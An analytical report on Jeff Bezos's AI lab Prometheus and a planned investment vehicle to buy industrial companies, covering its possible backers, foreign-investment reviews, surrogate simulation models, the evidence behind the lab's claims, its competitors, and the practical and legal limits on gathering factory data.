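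The conflict may do little harm in practice. The council gives advice, and the bank's description of it does not suggest that members vote on investments. Usually, an adviser with a conflict discloses his interest and leaves any discussion it affects, and people who do not report to his allies approve the deal. The launch announcement does not cover what happens if a council member asks for money. JPMorgan's code of conduct requires employees to disclose conflicts, but Bezos is not an employee, so the terms he accepted when he joined the council would matter more. The bank could resolve much of the concern by publishing those terms.

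JPMorgan has also owned shares in the lab since June, so it would benefit if the vehicle bought companies that then became the lab's customers. The bank might find the vehicle worth investing in partly because doing so would protect its stake in the lab.

### Money for the lab is not money for the vehicle

JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs all invested in the lab in June, but none of them has announced a commitment to the vehicle.

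An investor who likes the lab may not want to put money into the vehicle that would buy the companies. Shares in the lab could multiply in value or become worthless. Factories rarely multiply in value, but they usually keep some of it even if the software fails. BlackRock and Goldman also manage money for clients such as pension funds, and a client who agreed to a small stake in a young AI company has not thereby agreed to own industrial companies. The Journal's article did not name BlackRock, but as the largest asset manager, it could still be one of the "world's largest asset managers" that the article said Bezos was meeting.

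| Possible backer | Money in the lab | Reported link to the vehicle | Public position on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | none reported | early talks, February 2026 | declined to comment |
| Other Gulf funds | none reported | meetings with unnamed funds | none reported |
| Investors in Singapore | none reported | Bezos visited to raise money | none reported |
| JPMorgan | yes, June 2026 | preliminary talks, March 2026 | declined to comment |
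| BlackRock and Goldman Sachs | yes, June 2026 | none reported | none reported |
| Bezos | yes, both rounds | leads the effort; his own contribution is unreported | "we may buy parts of companies" |

Bezos could be the biggest backer. Investors generally expect the people who run a fund to put in some of their own money, and he was the largest investor in the lab's first round. His fortune has exceeded $200 billion in recent years. Most of it is in Amazon shares, so he would have to sell some and pay tax on the gain, or borrow against them. He already puts billions of dollars a year into Blue Origin, according to To Vima.

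If five sovereign wealth funds each promised $5 billion, which would be large by ADIA's standards, and JPMorgan contributed its entire initial $10 billion, the vehicle would have $35 billion. That would match the "tens of billions" reported by the Financial Times, but to reach $100 billion Bezos would need another $65 billion from his own fortune and other investors.

### How Washington reviews foreign investors

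The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the federal body that reviews foreign investment. The Treasury leads it, and its members include the departments of defense and commerce. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. No fixed percentage defines control. A 15 percent shareholder who can veto the choice of chief executive may have it, while a 30 percent shareholder with few rights may not.

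A 2018 law also lets the committee review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. Most weapons makers and many chip companies qualify because their products are subject to export controls. The committee can review a small stake in such a company if it gives the foreign investor a board seat or observer, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. CFIUS generally has no power over a passive stake, which carries none of these rights.

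A foreign investor can put money into a fund, and even sit on its advisory committee, without triggering a review of each purchase, but only if Americans manage the fund and make all its decisions. The investor also must not control the fund or see the companies' technical secrets. A vehicle run by Bezos and Bajaj could meet those conditions fairly easily as a partnership, but a holding company would need more care because large shareholders often expect board seats.

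The rights attached to ADIA's investment would therefore matter more than its size. If ADIA put $5 billion into a partnership and received only financial reports, the partnership could probably buy a missile supplier without a CFIUS review. If ADIA also bought 25 percent of the supplier's voting shares directly, it would have to notify CFIUS at least 30 days before the deal closed, because a foreign government owns ADIA. A full review can take three months or more.

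ADIA is used to investing passively. According to its statement to the IFSWF, it "does not actively seek to manage the public companies in which it invests". But the statement also mentions employees who serve as directors. Sovereign wealth funds also often like to buy stakes in individual companies alongside a fund, partly to save on fees, and in a defense company those stakes would be the most likely to cause trouble.

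ADIA's ties to China might also count against it if it sought a large direct stake in a chip company. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review process for investors from friendly countries, on condition that they keep their distance from America's adversaries. ADIA had added managers in China by the end of that year and was a leading investor in a China-focused portfolio run by CDH Investments, according to Reddy. The Pentagon separately checks foreign ownership of companies with classified contracts, which may have to report even a 5 percent foreign stake.

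### Raising money after the autumn sell-off

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. ADIA published its review in September and Mubadala set out its plans in early October, both before the worst of the drop. No backer has said publicly how the drop affected talks about the vehicle.

A fall in share prices can limit private equity investment even at a fund with plenty of cash. Suppose ADIA has $200 billion in private equity out of $1.1 trillion, or about 18 percent, and half of its total assets in listed shares. If those shares lose a fifth of their value, the total drops to $990 billion. Private equity then makes up just over 20 percent, above the top of ADIA's range, even though ADIA has bought no more of it. The autumn fall was probably milder for a fund with such varied holdings, but it would still have used up some of the room that ADIA had just made for private equity.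 Bezos's own contribution would shrink if Amazon's shares fell.

Lower prices would also let the vehicle buy more with its money. Chip suppliers are the most likely to become bargains on the Journal's list, since their shares had risen on demand for AI. But owners often refuse to sell for less than their company was worth a few months earlier, so a buyer may have to wait.

Borrowing could be the tighter constraint. Buyouts usually depend on loans, and lenders become cautious when markets fall. ADIA says on its page about 2024 that a lack of financing in the first half of that year limited the number of deals worth more than $5 billion, and that most buyers turned to companies worth $500 million to $2 billion. If the same happened to Bezos, he would have to buy many smaller companies instead of a few very large ones. Spending $100 billion at $1 billion per company would take a hundred purchases,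 and a lab of about 250 people could not work closely with that many companies at once.

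## What the lab is building

The vehicle's investors would be relying on software that Prometheus has not yet released. Bezos calls the lab's goal an "artificial general engineer", which Bajaj told CNBC means a set of tools to help engineers turn ideas into finished products much faster. GeekWire (2026) reported that in May Bezos compared it to "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts, but said he was oversimplifying.

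Prometheus wants its tools to be general enough to work on everything from smartphones to skyscrapers, according to Hoffman. That is ambitious because most engineering software handles one kind of problem, such as air flow or electrical circuits.

### From requirements to a finished valve

To design a fuel valve for a jet engine, for example, the engine maker starts with requirements: how much fuel must pass each second, at what pressure and temperature, how heavy the valve may be, and how many times it must open and close without leaking. Engineers choose a type of valve and draw its shape in CAD. Then they simulate it to see how the fuel flows, how hot the metal gets and where it might crack. These effects depend on each other, because hot metal expands and changes the gap the fuel flows through. If the engineers find a problem, they change the shape and simulate it again.

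Once the design looks good, a workshop makes a few prototypes, and test engineers run them until they leak or break. Other engineers plan how to make thousands of valves, deciding whether to cast the body or cut it from solid metal and how to inspect it. If the shape is too expensive to cast, the designers have to start again.

Prometheus aims to shorten almost all of this, up to the start of regular production. Bajaj told CNBC that he wanted better ways to create designs, to predict on a computer whether they will work, and to make sure from the beginning that a factory can build them. The lab's other focus is pre-production manufacturing, which means making prototypes in small numbers, often with 3D printers (Deutscher, 2026, *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*).

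Bezos has said the lab doesn't build robots, although he told Axios its tools could help design them. He told CNBC that it isn't building world models either. A world model is a neural network that learns, often from video, to predict how an environment will change, and developers use such models to train robots. The lab's models also predict physical behavior, so the two overlap. But a robot needs only a rough prediction of where a falling cup will land, while a valve designer may need the stress at one corner to within a few percent. GeekWire attributes the confusion about what the lab is building partly to outsiders who guessed from its staff's LinkedIn profiles.

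Faster simulation alone would fall far short of the tenfold speedup the lab wants. Suppose the valve takes 40 weeks: 2 for the requirements, 4 for drawing, 6 for simulation, 8 for making prototypes, 12 for testing and 8 for planning production. If simulation became instant, the project would still take 34 weeks. To finish in four weeks, the engineers would need to trust the simulations enough to skip most of the prototypes and tests. Bezos told CNBC that to go faster, engineers would have to simulate all of the physics, and even the manufacturing, inside a computer.

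He gave Hoffman a bolder example, in which 10 engineers do in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years. That would be ten times faster and take a hundredth of the labor.

### How a surrogate model works

To avoid running slow simulations, the lab is turning to surrogate models, neural networks that learn to predict a simulation's result. According to 宇航猿, Prometheus is building these models along with a single "multi-physics" model that would cover heat, forces, electromagnetism and other effects together.

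A conventional simulation program, or solver, works from partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change from place to place and over time. The solver divides the space inside the valve into millions of small cells and adjusts the values in each one until they all satisfy the equations. For one valve, the calculation is

u = S(g, c)

Here S is the solver, g is the shape of the valve, and c is the operating conditions, such as the fuel's pressure at the inlet and how far the valve is open. The result, u, is a field, which gives the pressure, speed or temperature at every point in the valve.

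The surrogate is a network f that takes the same shape and conditions and produces a prediction, û, that should be close to u:

û = f(g, c; θ) ≈ u

The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, of which there may be millions. To set them, the developers first run the solver on n different valves. Then they adjust θ to make the following total, L, as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ [ ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖² + λ‖Rᵢ(ûᵢ)‖² ]

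The letter i numbers the training cases from 1 to n, and Σ means adding them up. The first term in the brackets is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the solver's answer for valve i, added up over all the points in the valve. The second term is an optional penalty for breaking the laws of physics. Rᵢ measures how far a prediction violates the equations for valve i, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For example, liquid fuel barely compresses, so the amount flowing into any small region must equal the amount flowing out. If the network predicts that fuel disappears in the middle of the valve, the penalty goes up. When λ is zero, the network learns only from the solved examples.

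Deutscher mentions the neural operator, a popular type of network for this job. It learns to turn a description of a problem into a whole field, such as pressure, so engineers can get the value at any point rather than only on the grid used in training. Prometheus has not published the design of its own networks.

A trained network can produce a result in about a second. It can also help engineers work backward by estimating which change to the shape would most reduce the stress or pressure loss.

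Most of the computing time goes into preparing the training data and training the network. Suppose a solver takes 10 hours per valve shape, so that comparing 10,000 shapes would take 100,000 hours of computing. Engineers could instead solve 1,000 cases (10,000 hours), train a network on the results (500 hours) and use it to predict results for all 10,000 shapes at one second each (about 3 hours), for a total of about 10,500 hours.

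| Task | Solver alone | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shapes, no predictions rechecked | 100,000 hours | about 10,500 hours |
| 10,000 shapes, 1,000 rechecked with the solver | 100,000 hours | about 20,500 hours |
| 10,000 shapes, all rechecked | 100,000 hours | about 110,500 hours |
| 1,050 shapes, none rechecked | 10,500 hours | about 10,500 hours |
| 200 shapes, none rechecked | 2,000 hours | about 10,500 hours |

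Each prediction is 36,000 times faster than a run of the solver, but the whole project still takes about a tenth of the computing that the solver alone would. For fewer than about 1,050 shapes, the surrogate takes more computing than it saves. Engineers who need only 200 shapes could train it on fewer examples, but the predictions would probably be worse.

The comparison with 10,000 solver runs also overstates the surrogate's advantage. A good optimization program uses the results so far to choose the next shape, rather than trying shapes at random, so engineers might find a good valve in 200 runs, which would take 2,000 hours.

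A surrogate is most worth the cost of training when engineers use it repeatedly. A company that sells hundreds of similar valves can spread that cost over all of them, which isn't possible for a company that designs one unusual machine every ten years. The economic case for a general model is that if one network could handle valves, turbine blades and radio antennas, the lab would pay to train it once and each customer would need only a little extra training.

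### What studies have found

Many published claims about the speed of surrogates are overstated because researchers compared the surrogates with a poor solver. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 articles claiming that a surrogate beat a standard method on equations about fluids. In 60 of them (79 percent), the comparison was weak. Typical problems were an outdated solver or one that was needlessly slow because it was set to be far more accurate than the network.

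The best evidence that a network can beat a strong solver comes from weather forecasting. Bodnar, one of the lab's founding researchers, led a forecasting project at Microsoft. In *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), Bodnar, Bruinsma, Lucic and colleagues trained a network called Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. In high-resolution ten-day weather forecasts, Aurora did better than the leading conventional model on 92 percent of the measures they checked. It was also about 5,000 times faster, not counting training.

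A single network learned several related kinds of physics, which is close to what Prometheus wants to do for engineering. But weather is an unusually favorable subject because forecasters have decades of detailed records about one planet and find out every day whether they were right, while no such archive exists for jet engine valves.

Car design is closer to the lab's work. In *AB-UPT* (2025), Alkin, Bleeker, Kurle and colleagues trained networks to predict the airflow around cars, including in simulations with about 150 million cells. After less than a day of training on a single graphics processor, the network predicted the air pressure on a new car body within seconds, with an error of a few percent. Their most detailed data came from about 500 variations of one car, each of which took tens of thousands of processor-hours to simulate. So the study supports using a surrogate to refine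 an existing product, but it is much weaker evidence that a network can judge a new kind of vehicle.

Networks tend to do worse on cases unlike those they trained on, and record-breaking weather is a good test of this. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and colleagues (2025) compared several AI models, though not Aurora, with the main European solver on record heat, cold and wind. The solver was consistently more accurate. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, even though some of them beat the solver on ordinary days.

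This is a serious problem for a lab that wants to speed up invention, because inventors look for designs that nobody has tried. For example, an engineer might take a network trained on valves with smooth flow and give it a valve with a sharp edge, where the pressure drops so low that the fuel forms bubbles of vapor. These bubbles wear away the metal when they collapse. Because the training data included no such bubbles, the network may predict normal flow and give no warning. A solver can also miss the bubbles if the engineer leaves them out of the equations, but it doesn't need data from similar valves.

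The network's errors matter more when engineers search through many designs. Suppose 10,000 valves all perform equally well, and the network's predictions are off by a random amount, typically 3 percent. The valve with the best prediction will look more than 11 percent better than it is, because its error is the most favorable of the 10,000. Engineers therefore have to recheck the best designs with a solver. Checking the top 100 would add 1,000 hours in the earlier example, a modest amount of time to spend to avoid a bad choice.

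After that, they still have to build the valve. A new jet engine must pass a 150-hour endurance test before American regulators approve it, and the maker must also show that the engine can survive bird strikes and contain a broken fan blade. Regulators accept calculations for some requirements, but they expect the manufacturer to have checked the method against real tests. 宇航猿 likewise points out that a company cannot avoid reviews by the FAA and FDA, the aviation and drug regulators, by buying more computers.

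Building test engines and redesigning parts that fail take up much more of an engine's ten-year development than the required tests do. A 150-hour endurance test fits into a week of continuous running. Better predictions could reduce the number of failures and save years, even if the required tests stayed the same.

### The lab's own evidence

In June Bezos told CNBC that in internal benchmarks the lab had completed some simulations "much faster than you would do with traditional techniques". He gave no numbers and did not say which solver the lab had used for comparison or how accurate its own results were. Those details matter because of the weak comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim found.

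At Semafor's conference in November, Bezos said the lab's system could design an analog chip, a radio device or a valve within 12 hours, according to 宇航猿. An analog chip processes continuously varying signals, such as sound or radio waves. He said a team of 10 to 20 engineers would need six to nine months to do the same job. Tiarsmith also reports the 12-hour figure, but only for chips and radios.

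Taken literally, this is far better than the lab's own target, the tenfold speedup Bezos had been promising. Six months is about 4,400 hours, so a system that takes 12 hours would be more than 350 times faster. The 12 hours probably cover only the design, because a chip factory usually needs weeks or months to make the first samples of a new chip. The result is impressive if the human team's six to nine months also cover only the design, but the comparison is unfair if they include making samples and correcting mistakes.

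Analog chips are also a good choice for a demonstration because engineers already have fast, accurate circuit simulators, so an AI system can try thousands of designs and check each one. Success with chips would be weak evidence that the system could design a valve, because wear, leaks and small manufacturing errors are harder to simulate.

Neither account includes the requirements the system had to meet, the number of failed attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human preparation. It is also unclear whether anyone has built and tested any of these designs. The lab could settle much of this by giving its system and an outside team the same requirements, building both designs and publishing the measurements.

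The most detailed example is a helicopter for Mars. 宇航猿 writes that one of the lab's engineers, who had worked on the Mars helicopter at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, asked the system in a single prompt to design one again. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one shaft. It chose the two-rotor design, which is very similar to the helicopter NASA sent to Mars. It also worked out details such as the blade width for the thin Martian air, listed requirements, and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear.

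Asking about unclear requirements is useful, because a wrong assumption at the start can waste months. But the helicopter, Ingenuity, first flew on Mars in 2021, and NASA has published a great deal about its design. A model trained on text from the internet could have reproduced that design from its training data, and Prometheus has not said whether it excluded the material. The similarity to Ingenuity isn't proof of a good design either, because NASA has since studied larger Mars helicopters with six rotors. A better test would use a machine that no one has described in public, with experts judging the result before they know who designed it.

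Choosing a type of aircraft is also an early step that takes fairly little work. Ingenuity's engineers still had to keep its battery warm through the Martian night and test the rotors in a chamber filled with thin gas. Nothing in the account suggests that the lab's system did this kind of engineering.

Blue Origin is the only customer known to be trying the tools. It is testing them privately on two projects, according to 宇航猿, who does not identify the projects or report any results. In May Bezos had said only that the tools would help "companies like Blue immensely", so the trials are a sign of progress. Rocket engineers are demanding users, and they can compare the predictions with real engine tests. However, Bezos owns Blue Origin, so its use of the tools is weaker evidence that they are worth buying than a purchase by an independent company would be.

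All this evidence comes from the lab's founders or from people reporting what they said. It shows that Prometheus has working software and is willing to test it on real projects. It is not enough to estimate how much time or money an industrial company would save.

### Whether general AI agents could do the same work

CNBC's David Faber asked Bezos why large language models, which power coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, would not eventually do what Prometheus does. Bezos answered that language models are very good at knowledge work such as coding and math, but that reading a thousand books about gymnastics would not make him a good gymnast. At the November conference, according to 宇航猿, he said that if Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists were locked in a room and told to build a small oven, they would probably have no idea how.

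"You don't build a bridge or a jet engine through words," Bajaj told CNBC. He said engineers think about shapes, forces and how they change over time.

Language models can use engineering software, which weakens these arguments. An AI agent can write instructions for a CAD program, run an ordinary solver, read the results and change the shape. Human engineers work the same way, using software to calculate, for example, how fuel flows through a valve. Most professional engineering programs accept written commands, so an agent that is good at coding already has much of the skill it needs.

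Agents might save more time than surrogates. Bajaj said in November that preparing a simulation often takes days or weeks. Engineers have to simplify the drawing, divide it into cells and choose the settings. If preparation takes 40 hours and the solver takes 10, a surrogate that replaced only the solver would cut the total from 50 hours to about 40. An agent that did the preparation in one hour and then used the ordinary solver would cut it to 11.

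An agent with an ordinary solver is less practical when engineers need thousands of results, because it still has to wait 10 hours for each. The agent may also lack practical knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a certain alloy behaves in a certain mold. Bezos argues that this requires different training data, which the lab has to create or obtain from manufacturers.

The two approaches work well together, because an agent can use a surrogate for a quick estimate and a solver for the final check. Prometheus seems to be building both. 宇航猿 describes the lab's planned product as combining CAD, simulation and engineering agents, and the Mars helicopter began with a written request. The lab also owns Ace, the computer agent that General Agents developed.

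Prometheus therefore probably needs a good language model, and the companies that make language models could build or buy surrogates. It is unclear whether the language model or the surrogates would be harder to copy. Bajaj pointed out that specialization matters even among language models, citing Anthropic's strength in coding. But Anthropic achieved that with a general model, which supports his critics' argument at least as well as his own. No one has published a test in which the lab's system and a general agent with standard software design the same part.

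### Competitors, and the trouble with "general"

Several companies already sell parts of what Prometheus plans to build. PhysicsX uses AI to automate simulations, Deutscher writes, and the established software companies Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence have added AI to their engineering programs. Some of their tools also check whether a part complies with regulations. Synopsys bought Ansys, a leading maker of solvers, in 2025, so it can offer AI predictions alongside a solver that many engineers trust.

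宇航猿 also mentions Neural Concept, which works on engineering simulation, and P-1 AI, which is developing its own AI engineer. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, instead combines AI with robotic laboratories to discover new materials. It raised $300 million in its first round, some of it from Bezos. A new alloy from Periodic could one day be useful to a customer of Prometheus, so the two companies could complement each other.

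The older companies' software already holds their customers' designs, an advantage that money can't easily buy. Bajaj does not expect to replace that software. He told CNBC that CAD systems hold the official record of large products such as airplanes and jet engines. An engine maker would probably want the lab's tools to work with its existing files, which gives Autodesk and its competitors time to respond.

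A model that works across the whole of engineering would set Prometheus apart from all of them, but at least one insider doubts that this is possible. 宇航猿 quotes an unnamed early researcher at the lab as saying that there is no such thing as "one general engineer". Companies have good reason to employ specialists, because the equations for stress in steel are different from those for radio waves in a phone, and learning one may not help much with the other. Aurora did well on air, waves and pollution, but those subjects are closely connected.

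Bezos told CNBC that there are hundreds of kinds of welding and thousands of manufacturing processes. When Faber asked whether the lab would have to focus on a few, Bezos said it could do so only to some degree, because a single iPhone depends on a great many processes.

If the general model fails, Prometheus could still build good tools for particular products, such as valves or chips, but it would have to pay for new training data for each one. It would look much more like PhysicsX, with far more money. The investment vehicle would then do better buying companies that make similar things than buying a wide mix.

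Bezos has promised some early products but given no dates. He told CNBC that change would come "piece by piece" and be very significant within about ten years, the typical life of a buyout fund.

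## Why the lab might want factories' data

A model needs thousands of examples to learn to predict how a part will behave, and nobody has published such examples for most manufacturing processes. Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" for the lab to use, and would not explain how they are training their models. Training data will be the lab's biggest initial challenge, according to *Prometheus Raises Billions to Develop ‘Artificial General Engineer’ for Physical Product Creation*, an article on the 3D-printing trade site Fabbaloo. Buying factories would be one way to get that data.

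The most useful records are process settings, test results, inspection scans and failure reports. Companies keep them private because a competitor who had them could skip years of trial and error. Failure reports are especially sensitive, since a customer could use them to show that the company knew about a fault.

Some factories never collected the data. 宇航猿 writes that many traditional plants lack even basic digital monitoring equipment. For example, an operator may set an old furnace by its dial without recording the setting.

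Where records exist, they are hard to combine. A furnace may log temperatures by time of day, while the scanner files images by serial number and the quality department writes its findings in PDFs. To find out how hot the metal in a cracked part was, somebody has to know when workers poured it. Another plant may use different names for the same flaws, or count a crack only if it is longer than a certain length.

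### One crack in a casting

Bezos's example in November was precision casting, according to 宇航猿. The craft is thousands of years old and still depends on experienced workers, who search X-rays or CT scans for cracks, add insulation to certain spots on the mold, and try again.

Suppose a foundry is casting a jet engine bracket with a thick lug at the end of a thin arm. Workers make a wax copy of the bracket, coat it in ceramic, melt out the wax and pour metal into the hollow shell. Metal shrinks as it solidifies, so the lug needs extra liquid metal while it cools, and that metal has to flow through the arm. But the thin arm solidifies first, which cuts off the supply. The lug pulls apart inside as it shrinks, and a scan shows a small cavity with a crack running from it.

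A technician wraps ceramic-fiber insulation around the arm of the next mold so the metal there stays liquid longer. The bracket comes out sound, and the foundry continues with the order.

To learn from this, a model would need the bracket's shape, the alloy, the temperatures of the metal and the mold, the position and thickness of the insulation, and both scans. The foundry has probably kept the scans, because aircraft manufacturers usually require inspection records. The details of the insulation may exist only in the technician's memory. Without them, the files show identical settings for a cracked bracket and a sound one, and the model can't learn why only one cracked.

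The bracket could also have come out sound by luck. If one bracket in ten cracks, the next one has a 90 percent chance of being fine even if nobody changes anything. The foundry would have to make about 430 brackets with the insulation and 430 without it to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the insulation cut the crack rate from 10 percent to 5. At 200 brackets a year, that would take more than four years.

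Old records can also be misleading. Technicians insulate the molds they expect to give trouble, so insulated castings may crack more often than others, and a model trained on the records could learn that insulation causes cracks. A foundry can avoid this by insulating some molds at random and comparing the results. But that means scrapping extra parts, which an owner could order but an outside partner would have trouble persuading a foundry to do.

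### How the loop would work

Axios described the plan as a "virtuous cycle" in which the acquired companies would send data to Prometheus and presumably get its AI tools in return. Neither Bezos nor Bajaj has confirmed that data is a reason for the purchases.

The loop begins when the vehicle buys a company with useful records, or at least a plant where the lab can start collecting them. The quality of the records is hard to check before buying, because a careful seller will show bidders its accounts and main contracts but hold back detailed process data until the deal closes. The vehicle could buy a foundry and discover that its records are all on paper. It would then have to install sensors and wait, perhaps for years, until the foundry had made enough castings to produce useful data.

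Next, the lab has to link the records and train its models on them, which takes people who understand what the records mean. DEVELOP3D's *The Prometheus question for CAD* found from LinkedIn that relatively few of the lab's staff seemed to have a background in CAD or in making physical things. The lab has since grown and employs experienced engineers, but a foundry's own technicians are best able to explain its notes. If they left after the sale, the data would lose much of its value.

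To improve the company, the models would then have to produce better ideas than an experienced technician would have tried anyway. The foundry would also need permission to use them, because makers of critical aircraft parts often have to follow a fixed process that the customer has approved. Moving a piece of insulation could require new test castings and another approval, so the lab might not learn for months whether its advice was any good.

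Finally, what the lab learns at one company has to help the next. A model trained on nickel alloys in ceramic molds should be useful to another foundry that pours similar alloys, less useful to one that casts aluminum in steel dies, and hardly useful to a welding shop. If the vehicle owned 20 foundries of the same kind, the lab could help each one using records from the other 19, but if it owned 20 companies spread evenly over ten processes, each would have only one other to learn from. An architecture firm, one of the targets in the April reports, could contribute drawings but not furnace logs.

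### Getting data without buying a company

The lab already has other sources of data. El Cronista reported in February that it had acquired data from industries such as jet engines and computer chips to begin training its systems, but did not identify the sellers. In June the founders told Hoffman that their data came from the laws of physics and from test results supplied by manufacturers they declined to name. Bezos said some of it "comes from collaboration with companies that are improving their processes." He also told CNBC that the lab had looked for investors who were interested in manufacturing and could help. Such investors could introduce the lab to more manufacturers.

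The engineers the lab has been recruiting near New Delhi make accurate 3D models of parts. The lab can run simulations on these models to find out whether the parts work, which their shapes alone don't show. If the engineers drew 500 brackets and the lab simulated each one with 20 combinations of temperature and insulation, it would have 10,000 examples without needing confidential data from any factory.

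According to 宇航猿, Bajaj said in November that the lab's own simulations produce high-quality synthetic data (data generated by a computer rather than measured) and greatly reduce its dependence on companies' sensitive information. He said the lab could train its basic models without using a company's core proprietary processes.

Simulation also avoids some of the problems with the foundry's records. The computer can place the insulation at random, record exactly where it went and simulate thousands of cracked brackets without scrapping any metal.

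But errors in a simulation's assumptions carry over into its data. Whether the bracket cracks depends on how fast heat escapes through the mold, and this changes as the metal shrinks away from the ceramic and leaves a small gap. If the simulated heat escapes 20 percent too fast, all 10,000 examples contain the same error, and adding another 10,000 won't fix it. A few dozen real castings with temperature sensors in the molds might be enough to correct it. The lab would need a cooperative foundry for a few weeks to make them, or it might be able to make them itself in its West Oakland building, though no one has reported such a plan.

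Customers could become another source of data once the lab has a product. Sacra describes software that aerospace or automotive teams would use by uploading design files and performance targets. The lab could learn from those files only if the customers agreed, and many would probably refuse.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought data | quick access to past records | the seller decides what to include |
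| Collaboration | real test results, and engineers who can explain them | the partner can refuse trials or leave |
| 3D models made in India | accurate shapes | no evidence of how the parts perform |
| Simulation | unlimited examples, including failures | every example shares the same wrong assumptions |
| Ownership | full access to the plant, with freedom to add sensors and run trials | high price, and limits set by customers and governments |

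A buyer that acquires a company for its data also gets a working business, so the purchase is less extravagant than it sounds. Suppose a foundry is worth $1 billion and a license to use its data costs $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. If the buyer paid a 30 percent premium for the foundry and later sold it for $1 billion, it would lose $300 million. Owning the foundry would have to bring in at least $250 million more than the license to be the better choice. Some of that could come from the foundry's profits, but then the data would no longer be the main reason to buy it.

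### Whether the founders' remarks weaken the case

Bajaj told Hoffman, "We create that data for the most part ourselves." On the same day, Bezos told CNBC that the lab also had to get data sets that are "very hard to access." Both statements can be true. If the lab trained a model on 10,000 simulated castings and 50 real ones, it would have made 99.5 percent of the data itself, but the model's accuracy might depend on the 50 real ones.

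In November, according to 宇航猿, Bezos advised companies with unique data not to share it and to guard against leaks. This is odd advice from someone who needs manufacturers' data, but he may have wanted to reassure potential customers that they could use the lab's tools without giving up their secrets. If companies take the advice, the lab will struggle to get the best data through licenses or partnerships, which makes buying the companies more attractive.

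But the same advice would apply to any company the vehicle bought. A foundry it owned might have half as many cracked castings as its competitors because its technicians know where to put the insulation. If the lab learned this from the foundry's records and sold the knowledge to every other foundry as software, the lab's investors would gain and the vehicle's investors would lose the advantage they paid for. The vehicle would need to charge the lab for the data or withhold the most valuable part, though withholding it would break the loop.

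Bezos doesn't seem to be counting on exclusive data. When Hoffman asked whether the data was proprietary, Bezos replied that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats," meaning barriers that keep competitors out. He did call the lab's data "very differentiated" on CNBC, though. If the lab doesn't need exclusive rights, it can license most of the data it needs.

Prometheus therefore probably does not have to buy companies just to train its general models. Data is a good reason to own a few plants where the lab can run trials, but it does little to justify spending $100 billion.

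### Legal limits on moving the data

Contracts with customers can limit what a company's new owner may do with its files. Many suppliers make parts from their customers' drawings, as Precision Castparts does for engine makers, and their contracts typically let them use a drawing only to fill the order. Those terms still apply after a sale, and some contracts allow the customer to cancel if the supplier changes hands. Because the lab would be a separate company from any foundry acquired, the foundry would usually need the customer's consent to send the lab a drawing. An engine maker could easily refuse, especially if the lab also worked with its rivals.

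The foundry could remove the confidential details and send only temperatures and crack rates, but this data would be of little use without the bracket's shape, which caused the cracking. It might be better for the foundry to cast its own test shapes and share the results.

Companies that design their own products, such as many valve makers, are more promising because they generally own the designs. But they may also license technology from others, or make military parts from drawings that the government lets them use only for government orders.

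Older contracts may not mention AI. A customer could argue that it never agreed to let its data be used to train a model for other companies. The foundry could answer that its technicians have always applied what they learned on one job to the next. A supplier with 300 customers might have to settle the question with each of them.

Customers' consent would not be enough to use data from military work. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and the technical data needed to make them. The Commerce Department has separate rules for technology with both civil and military uses, including some methods of casting turbine blades for civil jet engines. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled data to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even in San Francisco. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, but sharing the data with a French researcher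 on a work visa could require a license.

The rules would affect each of the lab's locations differently. Since 2024 the United States has let approved British organizations receive many military items and data without individual licenses, though some sensitive technology is excluded. The London office might qualify. Switzerland and India have no equivalent arrangement, so staff in Zurich or near New Delhi would generally need a license before working with an American missile supplier's files.

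A trained model raises a harder problem. If an engineer in Zurich could ask it how to cast a missile part and get the supplier's settings, the lab could hardly claim that the data had stayed in the United States. To be safe, the lab could use approved staff to train a separate model in the United States. It could also install a copy of its general model at the supplier and continue training it on site. The supplier would still benefit, but the lab could not freely use what that copy had learned to help the next company. Defense and aerospace, two of the three industries on the Journal's list, are therefore among the hardest in which to make the loop work.

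## How a bought company could become more valuable

The vehicle's investors would need the companies themselves to gain value, because the need for data would not justify spending $100 billion on them. The February article in El Cronista compared the plan with funds, set up by the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and General Catalyst, that buy traditional companies and hope to raise their profit margins with technology. Hoffman said the aim for Bezos's portfolio was to use the lab's models to make things faster and more cheaply. Neither Bezos nor Bajaj has published a purchase price or a profit target, so any estimate has to use invented figures.

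### What "disrupted by AI" means for the price

A company "disrupted by AI" could be one that is already losing business or a healthy one that AI will probably affect later. Wilkins, in *Eat the World*, took the Financial Times to mean the first, and summed up the tactic as "break it, then buy it."

The article mostly supports the second meaning. Its opening mentions companies that AI has already affected, but it describes the holding company in the future tense, saying that Bezos and Bajaj would invest in companies they expect their own technology to affect. The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical* similarly summarized later Financial Times reporting as describing a plan to buy stakes in companies that "could or would be disrupted" by the lab's work. Prometheus has not released a product, so any company that AI has already hurt was hurt by other developers' AI.

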